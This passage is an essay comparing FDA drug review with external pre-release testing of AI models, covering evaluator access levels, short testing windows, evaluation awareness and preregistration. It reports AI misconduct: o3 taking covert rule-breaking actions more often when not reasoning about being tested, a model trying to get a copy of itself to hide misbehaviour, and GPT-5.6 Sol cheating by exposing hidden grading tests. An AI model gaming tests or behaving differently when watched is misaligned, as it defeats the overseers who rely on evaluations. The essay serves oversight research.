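| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective and full access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, and rules on employee access | More than 20 business days | Some backdoors and hidden behaviour; deliberate underperformance; errors in the developer's own tests |

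More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. An extra month of sending prompts is unlikely to expose a well-hidden backdoor, and a thousand pages of internal results are of little use to an evaluator with three days to read them.

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for big jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. If evaluations before release are supposed to influence that decision, as Phase 3 trials influence a drug's approval, most new frontier models would need AL3.

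### The European code and the evaluators' own standard

The 20 days come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories are expected to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. For most of the serious risks the Code covers, and most methods of testing for them, at least 20 business days is appropriate. The standard for access is vague. Developers can meet it through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, and Charnock and colleagues designed AL1, AL2 and AL3 to match those three phrases. They acknowledge that others could read the Code differently, and they warn that following best practice isn't necessarily enough to comply.

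They derive much of AL1 from what the Code says about related matters. For example, the Code requires developers, after a model's release, to let outsiders study the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought. It would be odd if evaluators got less before release, when their findings could still lead to changes. The Code also calls for tests of how well the safeguards hold up under attack, which are hard to run without knowing what the safeguards are.

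Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. It sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. The evaluator must have enough technical access to assess what it claims to assess, so a test of what a model knows might need only prompts, while a claim about its hidden goals might need much more. AEF-1 also recommends that, where relevant, the developer share the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user's), information about its training, existing test results and known vulnerabilities. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the evaluator should be able to as well. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, AEF-1 says that evaluating a substantially new system often takes at least 20 business days.

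Tying the required access to the claim being made is sensible, and it gives evaluators a way to refuse. An evaluator with a week of black-box access can still publish a useful result, as long as it doesn't claim to have ruled out anything that only deeper access could show. But AEF-1 binds only evaluators, so it can't make developers grant the access it calls for.

### Days instead of months

In practice, most evaluators have had much less than 20 business days. The UK AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model on 29 September. The institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test it, which Anthropic described as fairly short notice. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures for other models, mostly from system cards, using Claude for the research and spot-checking the results. METR had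 six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Many system cards give no duration, so the typical window could be longer or shorter.

The longest recent window in the list was for GPT-5. METR got its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and worked on it for three weeks. OpenAI hasn't said whether METR kept access until the day before release. If so, METR had exactly 20 working days, just enough to meet the minimum for AL1.

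The shortest access period was for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, when the British institute had three working days. Apollo received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. This was probably the right decision, and the system card at least recorded it. But Anthropic released the model on schedule, whereas a drug sponsor would have had to wait if the FDA's reviewers had run out of time.

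Comparing three days with the FDA's six months is a little unfair, because software tests are quick to run. But people still have to design the tests and read the transcripts to find out what happened, and a short window leaves little time for either.

An access agreement is the contract or understanding that sets what an evaluator may see, and two evaluations in 2026 show what one typically provides. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version without its guardrails, both through an API, which lets outsiders send prompts to a model on the company's servers. METR also got the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, this is fairly good black-box access with some added information.

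The agreement for Claude Opus 5.5 was narrower. METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days, half of what the Code recommends, and used five tasks, one of them a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR wanted to know whether the new model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It described the evaluation as preliminary and said it didn't assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably does what its developer intends. Someone who read in the system card that METR had tested Opus 5.5 could easily assume that the tests covered alignment.

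GPT-5.6 Sol took shortcuts and misbehaved in other ways quite openly, which METR found reassuring in one respect because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If the next model misbehaves less, it may be better behaved, or training may have taught it to avoid getting caught. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't show which, because that takes "deep access to internal systems".

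### Evaluators inside the company

One way to get that access is to stop tying evaluations to releases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI inside the company and how fast its capabilities were improving. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. Testing a single released model couldn't have supported that conclusion, because the conclusion depends as much on the company's monitoring as on the model.

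In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners regulators place inside large banks. They also resemble FDA inspectors, but Anthropic can ask them to leave, which a bank or drug company can't do with its inspectors.

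Anthropic is planning something similar with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see. Each firm expects to spend at least $1 billion on this work over five years, so the access these first arrangements allow may become the standard.

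There is some evidence that deeper access changes what evaluators conclude. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Two weeks later, after Anthropic had shared extensive private data, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risks of automating AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It would be hard to challenge a company on that point using only the company's summary. The two reviews covered different subjects, so they aren't a clean comparison.

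The extra data did not settle everything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. An FDA reviewer with a patient's file usually knows what a heart attack is, but AI evaluators with comparable access can still disagree about what counts as a sign of a problem.

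### What governments get to see

Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models by agreement with the developer, and they haven't had noticeably more time than private evaluators. For Claude Opus 4.5, the British institute had eight days. The American centre, then called CAISI, had a week, including two or three days of attacking the model's safeguards. It had another week for Opus 4.6.

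But governments have sometimes seen more of the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their protective filters, along with details such as how the filters were built, their known weaknesses and the scores they assigned to particular prompts. This information would help an attacker, and developers may be readier to share it with a government than with a small nonprofit. The European Commission is in a stronger position than either institute because the AI Act lets it demand access to a general-purpose model, including the source code, when it investigates a developer.

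The US government has tried to make early access routine but voluntary. Executive Order 14409, the June order that ruled out licensing, asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the previews would go to national security agencies and cover the models most capable of cyberattacks. The 30-day window is about 20 to 22 working days, close in length to the European one.

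The order called for a framework setting out how the tests would work. On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had met their deadline two days earlier but wouldn't disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It covers tests of models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, and came a few weeks after rogue AI agents broke into several companies. The White House hadn't published it when CBS News asked about it on 10 September, or by 13 October.

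The secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether the government gets the equivalent of AL1 or AL3. Hiding the tests themselves is reasonable, because a developer who saw them could train a model to pass them. The case for hiding which models are covered, or what kind of access companies must provide, seems weaker. The FDA publishes what an application must contain but keeps each application's contents confidential.

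Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If American agencies insisted on testing first or alone, the UK institute, which is among the most experienced evaluators, could lose the few days it gets before release. Two institutes testing at the same time would take no longer than one, and each might find things the other had missed.

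### A model may recognise the test

An AI model can sometimes tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour, an ability called evaluation awareness. No part of drug regulation prepares anyone for this. Trials use blinding because patients may behave differently when they know they are in a trial, but the drug itself has the same chemistry there as in a patient's home.

Evaluators usually detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested by reading its chain of thought. Several recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, have written that they might be in a test. This shows that they have the suspicion, but not that it affects what they do. To find that out, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of the model o3 and measured how often it then took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*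 (2026) reports that o3's rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages speculating about a test. When they inserted such passages in a second comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3 behaved worse when it wasn't thinking about being tested, and a tester who relied on its unedited behaviour would have been too optimistic.

This is good evidence because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves instead of only observing a correlation. This also required access that ordinary black-box testers don't have, since they can at best read the reasoning.

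A model may also suspect that it is being tested without writing that down. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview with detectors built from the model's activations on contrasting sets of prompts, and with a tool that translates activations into words. It found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases and written awareness in 0.8%. Another Anthropic method found signs of awareness in 16% of cases where the model had never mentioned it. Many outside evaluators don't get the full chain of thought, and even one who did would have seen only the 0.8%.

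Apollo, which wrote the post with the auditing organisation AVERI, concludes that evaluators looking for deception need access to activations, the chain of thought, fine-tuning and models with reduced safeguards, and should also be able to steer the model. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested and found that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is the closest thing AI has to blinding in a drug trial, although here the aim is to stop the product from detecting the trial. Under Apollo's broader rule of parity, outsiders should get an equivalent of any access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

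The parity rule is the strongest part of the argument. A developer that steers its model in its own tests has already accepted that unsteered results are less trustworthy, so it can hardly claim that outside evaluators don't need to steer the model too. The rule would also be fairly easy to apply, because system cards often describe the methods developers use internally.

Apollo overstates the case when it says evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and always materially affects the results. Rates of 6.5% or 16% don't establish this, though it may be a prudent rule for testers. The detectors can also make mistakes, and nobody has an independent record of what a model suspected to check them against. Steering might make a model behave worse partly by disturbing it in ways unrelated to awareness. Apollo also specialises in testing for deception, so it would benefit from the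 access it recommends, though this doesn't make it wrong.

The argument applies most directly to tests of whether a model would deceive or disobey its overseers, because a model can easily behave well for an afternoon. It matters less for tests of whether the model can help someone grow a virus. A model could hide that ability by sandbagging, but an evaluator who can fine-tune the model has a reasonable chance of recovering it.

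Records of real work can partly substitute for white-box methods. OpenAI gave METR information about incidents that its monitoring had caught during internal use of its models, including attempts by a model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Because such incidents were not staged, an evaluator who can read the records has less need to fool the model into believing a test is real. But the evaluator has to rely more on the developer to have caught the incidents that mattered and shared all of them.

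### The developers' objections

Developers have a serious security argument against giving evaluators this access. According to Charnock and colleagues, log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and activations and gradients might let someone reconstruct some of its parameters. Knowing how a filter works makes it easier to get around. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas between them.

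Small evaluators are also tempting targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and ran up a large bill using public models. In May, others systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had mistakenly left exposed. They failed, and METR believes no sensitive information got out in either incident, but it called both near misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that held confidential material from every leading developer might be a more valuable target than any one of them.

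Many of the safeguards avoid giving the evaluator anything that could leak. The developer can keep the parameters on its own servers and provide fairly deep access through an API. It can also have evaluators work in its offices on its laptops, as Anthropic now does with METR. Other industries use accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and rules that limit each person's access to what the job requires. Cryptographic tools may eventually let an evaluator run a test without seeing the model, but they are still clumsy and slow for large models.

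None of this stops people from remembering what they have seen. The FDA has this problem too, because the same reviewers handle the secrets of competing drug companies. It relies on criminal penalties and on staff whose careers are in public service. Private evaluators work under non-disclosure agreements, and some of them will go on to jobs at AI companies. A law giving evaluators a right of access could reasonably also impose the FDA's duty of secrecy on them.

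The other objection is about staff time. Someone at the company has to set up the access, answer questions and supervise the more sensitive work, often while everyone is preparing for a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators, and using standards such as AEF-1 so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every agreement from scratch. They argue that AL2 is clearly feasible now. Companies already invite evaluators in voluntarily, but mostly give them shallow access that takes little effort to provide. This doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the benefits of deeper access may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies may have held back deeper access after deciding it wasn't worthwhile.

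Security is a strong reason to withhold gradients but a weak reason to limit evaluators' time, since an evaluator who uses the same API for 20 days instead of three learns few extra secrets. It is also a weak reason to withhold the results of the company's own tests once the company has removed anything dangerous from them. The main drawback of a longer window is that the developer has to release the model later or start the evaluation earlier, and it could avoid much of the delay by giving evaluators checkpoints while it is still training the model.

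Evaluators would need more people to use this access. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. She also pointed out that surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator with only the model may be testing the wrong thing.

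| | FDA reviewer | Government AI institute | Private evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law | Agreement with the developer in Britain and the US; the European Commission can demand access | Access agreement with the developer |
| The product | Full description of the drug and how the company makes it | Model before release; sometimes several versions of its safeguards | Usually the model through an API, sometimes with raw chain of thought and a version without guardrails |
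| The company's own data | Results for every patient, open to reanalysis | Varies; the US framework is unpublished | Usually selected results and answers to questions; far more for METR's team at Anthropic |
| Entry to premises | Right to inspect | No general right in Britain or the US | By invitation |
| Time | Six to ten months | Three working days to eight days in the cases above; 30 days under the voluntary US order | About six days to four weeks before release; longer for teams inside a company |
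| Duty of secrecy | Criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets | Government secrecy rules | Usually a non-disclosure agreement |
| If the company refuses access | The FDA can reject the drug | The developer can usually still release the model | The developer can still release the model |

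## Fixing the question before seeing the answer

An evaluator with good access can run one test many times, with different prompts, tools and scoring rules, and get a different result each time. Whoever chooses which result to report has a lot of influence over the conclusion. Drug researchers faced this problem long before AI evaluators. Their main remedy is preregistration, which means making a dated record of what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they see any data.

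### Twenty chances to be wrong

Suppose the imaginary blood-pressure drug does nothing. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if a useless drug would do that well by luck less than 5% of the time. One test of one outcome therefore has about a 5% chance of a false success. But the sponsor could measure pressure sitting and standing, in the morning and at night, count strokes and hospital visits, and then look at men, women and the over-65s separately. If it ran 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false success would be

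1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. Real outcomes overlap, since someone whose pressure is high in the morning usually has high pressure at night too, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. It would still be well above 5%, and a reader who saw only the successful test would have no way of knowing.

Sponsors can correct for this by making each test harder to pass. If they allow a 0.25% chance of a false positive on each of the 20 tests instead of 5%, the overall chance of a false success falls back to about 5%, but they need more patients to detect a drug that works. Most prefer to name one primary endpoint, or a few, and treat everything else as supporting evidence.

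The sponsor also fixes the number of patients. If patients' readings typically vary by 12 points, the standard formula calls for about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit of 5 points. Fixing the number also keeps the sponsor from checking the results every week and stopping when they happen to look good. That practice raises the risk of a false success, much as extra outcomes do.

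The analysis plan settles smaller matters, such as which statistical method to use and how to handle a patient who missed her last appointment. Each is another chance to pick the better-looking answer. According to FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the plan should describe the main analysis in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it exactly.

### What to do about the patients who quit

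In the imaginary trial, the drug group's average fall was 14 points without the 20 people who quit because of dizziness and 11.2 with them. Both figures are calculated correctly, but they answer different questions. A sponsor that chooses its question after seeing the results can choose the one that makes the drug look better.

E9(R1) is an international guideline that deals with this problem. Regulators and drug companies agreed on it in 2019 through the International Council for Harmonisation, and the FDA adopted it two years later. Under the guideline, the sponsor should define an "estimand" before designing the trial. An estimand is a precise description of the effect that the trial is meant to estimate. The definition has to cover intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and change what a measurement means or whether anyone can take it. Examples include quitting treatment,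 taking a second drug and dying.

The guideline describes five strategies for dealing with them. For a patient who quits because of dizziness, they work like this:

| Strategy | What the analyst does | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Uses her twelve-week reading anyway | What happens to people who start this drug, including those who stop? |
| Composite variable | Counts quitting as a treatment failure | How many people do well on the drug and stay on it? |
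| While on treatment | Uses her readings up to the day she quit | How well does the drug work for as long as people take it? |
| Hypothetical | Estimates what her reading would have been if she had stayed on the drug | How well would the drug work if nobody had to stop? |
| Principal stratum | Compares only people who could tolerate the drug, whichever group they are in | How well does the drug work in people who can tolerate it? |

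The FDA doubts that regulators should care how a drug would perform if the people it made ill had kept taking it, since failing to tolerate a treatment may itself be a bad outcome. A hypothetical strategy makes more sense when the trial's doctors had to offer patients a rescue medicine for ethical reasons and the sponsor wants to know how the drug would perform without it.

The principal stratum strategy is also easy to get wrong. A sponsor can't apply it by comparing the people who finished in each group, because the placebo group's finishers include some who would have quit if they had taken the real drug. The imaginary sponsor made this comparison when it reported a 5-point benefit.

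The choice affects the trial's design as well as its report. Including the people who quit shrinks the benefit to 2.2 points, and the sponsor would need roughly 470 people in each group, instead of 90, to detect it. The sponsor would prefer to learn this before recruiting anyone.

### How registration became compulsory

A trial plan protects nobody if the sponsor keeps it private. In 1997 Congress told the government to set up a public registry of trials for serious diseases, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000. Many sponsors ignored it at first. The editors of the leading medical journals then announced that they would not publish any trial that began recruiting after 1 July 2005 unless its researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The editors had no legal power, but their threat was effective because sponsors need those journals to persuade doctors.

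A 2007 federal law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, required sponsors to register most drug trials after Phase 1. Sponsors have until 21 days after the first patient enrols, slightly looser than the editors' rule, and many must also post their results. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that researchers often still change a primary outcome partway through. Outsiders can at least catch these changes by checking the registry.

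The best-known evidence that registration matters comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

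Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to present that outcome as their main result, they could have claimed success in about half of the later trials, not far from the earlier rate.

This doesn't prove that registration caused the drop, because anything else that changed around 2000 could also have caused it. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few explanations. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, and industry was heavily involved in them, which should have made the results more favourable. But ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials.

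The trials they list also differ in what they measured, which may explain some of the drop. About half of the earlier trials measured things like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and strokes, which are harder to prevent. This difference can't fully explain the drop either, because roughly half of the earlier trials that counted such events also reported a benefit. Registration probably explains some of the drop, but we can't tell how much from 55 trials.

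### In a safety test, the tempting mistake is a low score

A drug sponsor hopes for a high score, but a developer testing whether its model can break into computer networks usually hopes for a low one, because a high score means more safeguards or a later release.

Suppose the model's true average on a hacking test is 52, its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards at 50. The developer runs the test five times. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five falls on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, or about 4.7 points, so the developer can expect a lowest score of about 47.3. A single run has a 31% chance of coming in under 50. The chance that at least one of the five does is

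1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84

A developer free to choose its run could therefore report that this model was below the threshold 84% of the time.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Testers are more likely to look for a bug in the test when a score is surprisingly high than when it is as low as they expected. More often, they stop trying to draw out the model's abilities too early. Such weak elicitation makes a model look safe, and there is always another prompt or tool left to try. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the largest budget. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure, and says that evaluators who run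 out of budget while the score is still rising should report the result as a lower bound.

Drug regulators face a version of this problem in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug is not meaningfully worse than an old one. In an ordinary trial, sloppy work usually hurts the sponsor, because patients who skip their pills or switch to something else make the two groups look alike and the drug seem ineffective. The same sloppiness helps the sponsor in a non-inferiority trial, where the goal is for the groups to look alike. FDA warns that strategies that count patients regardless of what they took may need rethinking in these trials. A test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability has the same weakness, because careless work tends to produce the result the developer wants.

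A preregistered plan for such a test should therefore set a minimum effort, such as a token budget, a number of attempts and a list of tools, and let the testers do more. It should also specify how they will combine the runs. If they want to know the most the model can do, they should report the best setup they found instead of the average over good and bad ones. But they should rerun that setup first, because the highest of five noisy scores is too high by the same 4.7 points.

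A model's harness, the software that gives it tools and memory, can change its score a great deal. OpenAI recommends using a shared harness, or a fixed set of them, to compare models, and the strongest credible harness to support claims about what a model can do. As with the estimand, the evaluator has to decide what the score should measure before choosing how to produce it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

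METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows the uses and limits of a fixed rule. METR gave the model its usual set of software tasks to measure its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

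The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Cheating fits the definition of an intercurrent event quite well, because it happens after the test starts and changes what a pass means. METR's standard rule is a composite strategy because it treats cheating as another way to fail, just as the dizzy patient is counted as a treatment failure. Counting cheating as success is a treatment policy strategy, because it uses the final score regardless of how the model achieved it.

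Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated has the same flaw as comparing only the patients who finished a trial, although it looks neutral. The model didn't cheat at random, and discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The right strategy depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a long software project should count cheating as failure, because a real project has no hidden answer to find. Someone worried about break-ins might care more about the cheating than the task, since finding and exploiting a hidden weakness is a hacking skill. A hypothetical strategy would estimate how the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. METR could do this fairly directly by closing the loopholes and rerunning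 the tasks, an option drug researchers don't have with a patient who has already quit.

METR had its rule before it tested this model, so nobody can reasonably accuse it of picking 11.3 hours because it liked the number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to its analysis code and raw data, and a standing public method like this serves much of the same purpose as a preregistration. But METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

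One reason is the shortage of long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set would take a person 16 hours or more. Suppose the estimate used only five 16-hour tasks, and that β, which sets how steeply success falls in the time-horizon formula, was 0.7. A model that passed three tasks would have a horizon of about 29 hours, and one that passed four would have a horizon of about 116 hours. METR's real calculation is more stable because it uses all the tasks, but reclassifying a few attempts at long tasks can still change the result substantially.

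Applying a rule about cheating also requires people to read transcripts and decide which attempts were cheating. According to OpenAI, when METR tested GPT-5.4, the first pass gave a horizon of roughly 13 hours, and human review cut it to about 6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon was more than twenty times as long when cheating counted as success as when it counted as failure. METR adds that task wording and harness prompts may affect how often a model cheats, so those belong in a plan too.

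METR instead judged the model from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. This was sensible, and METR was open about it, but a fixed plan is supposed to make such after-the-fact judgements unnecessary. A drug sponsor whose main analysis had broken down like this would probably have to run another trial.

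METR has since updated its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Scoring this kind of work takes human judgement, so the plan has to specify who the judges are and what they should look for.

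### Two preregistered AI studies

Few AI evaluators preregister anything. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calls the practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". His study (March 2026, revised in October) is one of the exceptions. Gringras, who has a medical degree, borrowed much of the design from clinical trials.

Gringras wanted to know whether safety scores still hold when a model works inside a scaffold, a program that organises its work in several steps. Most safety tests just send the model a question. He ran six models on four sets of safety questions, both directly and through each of three scaffolds. He registered his hypotheses, scoring rules and main statistical model before collecting data, and analysed 60,112 answers.

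He also registered a margin of 2 percentage points, within which he would treat a scaffold as making no practical difference. Non-inferiority trials use such a margin to distinguish a test that found no harm from one good enough to rule harm out. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but inside the margin. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives each to a separate copy of the model and merges the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points.

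The effect varied widely between models. On questions that test sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8 points. Gringras then noticed that most of the copies never received the multiple-choice options, so they were answering a different kind of question. In a follow-up with matched questions, he found that changing the format from multiple choice to open-ended shifted safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, although he also had to score the two formats differently. He had fixed the follow-up's design before running it, but he labelled it exploratory because he got the idea from the main results.

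The study also has a table of its departures from the plan. Gringras added a sixth model and replaced his main statistical method. A configuration error halved the answer length he had planned to allow the scaffolds. The 500 sycophancy questions he had registered turned out to be factual questions about AI, so he kept them as a control and added real sycophancy questions in a dated addendum. Only one of his four predictions about particular question sets held up. This account is messier than those in most papers, and also more believable. Without the registered plan, readers would not have known that the original sycophancy questions were a mistake.

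The date on a preregistered plan, however, is weaker evidence in AI than in medicine that the plan came before the results. A drug researcher can't see the results before treating patients, but a researcher studying a model that is already on sale can test it a hundred times and then preregister the best version of the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that extra runs cost almost nothing, so its template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests as well as fix the exact model version and prompts.

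In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a neater solution, in which a researcher commits to a procedure and then runs it on the first suitable model that a company releases afterwards. Nobody outside the companies can try the procedure on that model beforehand, because it isn't available yet.

Their study concerns researchers who use models to label data, not safety tests. They chose two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, models sorted 100 peer reviews into human-written and AI-written, though all the reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots. In the other, models compared the calories in pairs of food diaries from people who had not changed their diet. They tried 11 setups on 20 models and counted a "hack" whenever a setup produced the false effect. Moving to the next model removed the effect in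 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. They also preregistered an experiment in March 2026. When the next model appeared six days later, 6 of the 7 setups that had produced the false effect on the previous model no longer did.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that hacks often don't carry over from one model to the next. A simpler explanation for the food diaries is that many of the hacks may have been luck, which wouldn't be expected to repeat on any model. They counted a hack when a model picked the second day at least 53 times in 100, and 100 coin tosses would reach that threshold about 31% of the time. The protocol still works if the hacks were luck, because it requires a fresh result.

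An external evaluator could adopt this protocol easily, since it often has to wait for the next model anyway. It could file its plan before the developer gives it access. The developer has been testing checkpoints for months, so it would have to commit before training to get the same protection. Thomas and colleagues benefit when a carefully tuned prompt fails on the next model, but for an evaluator trying to draw out a dangerous ability, the prompts that worked best on the last model might underrate the new one. This is another reason to fix the minimum effort in advance and leave testers free to try new prompts.

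### Capability thresholds are not yet endpoints

The capability thresholds in developers' safety policies resemble preregistered endpoints. Each one sets in advance what a model would have to be able to do before the company adds safeguards or holds it back. This is much better than deciding afterwards, but a primary endpoint has to be more specific. To match one, a developer would have to specify the version of the model and its tools, the tasks, what counts as success, how to treat runs in which the model cheats or refuses, and the score that meets the threshold.

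Policies tend to describe a situation in the world rather than a measurement. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its Critical level for AI self-improvement at roughly the point where AI can fully automate AI research. METR did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol had reached this level. But the framework doesn't define the level in hours, so even if the time horizon of 11.3 hours had been undisputed, someone would still have had to decide what it implied.

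Doctors accept a fall in blood pressure as a stand-in for fewer strokes because decades of trials have connected the two. Test scores are a similar stand-in for the thresholds in AI safety policies, but nobody has comparable evidence connecting them, and for the worst harms nobody wants to collect it.

METR was uncertain whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is a sign of the problem. People argue about drug trials too, but seldom about whether the primary endpoint came out positive.

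A developer could get closer by attaching a test to each threshold and promising to act on the result. The promise should cover uncertainty in that result. Under METR's standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, but the confidence interval extended to 40 hours. If the limit were 20 hours, the model would pass on the estimate but fail on the upper end of the interval. Non-inferiority trials use the unfavourable end, and safety thresholds should probably do the same. This would also give developers a reason to pay for more precise tests.

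A single summary score for safety would be a poor test. Gringras estimated how consistently such a score would rank models across his question sets and scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. He got 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, and concluded that nobody should base a release decision on it. A separate test for each kind of harm, in the setup people will use, would be better, even though this brings back the problem of multiple tests. Here, running many tests mostly produces false alarms, which a developer can check before release.

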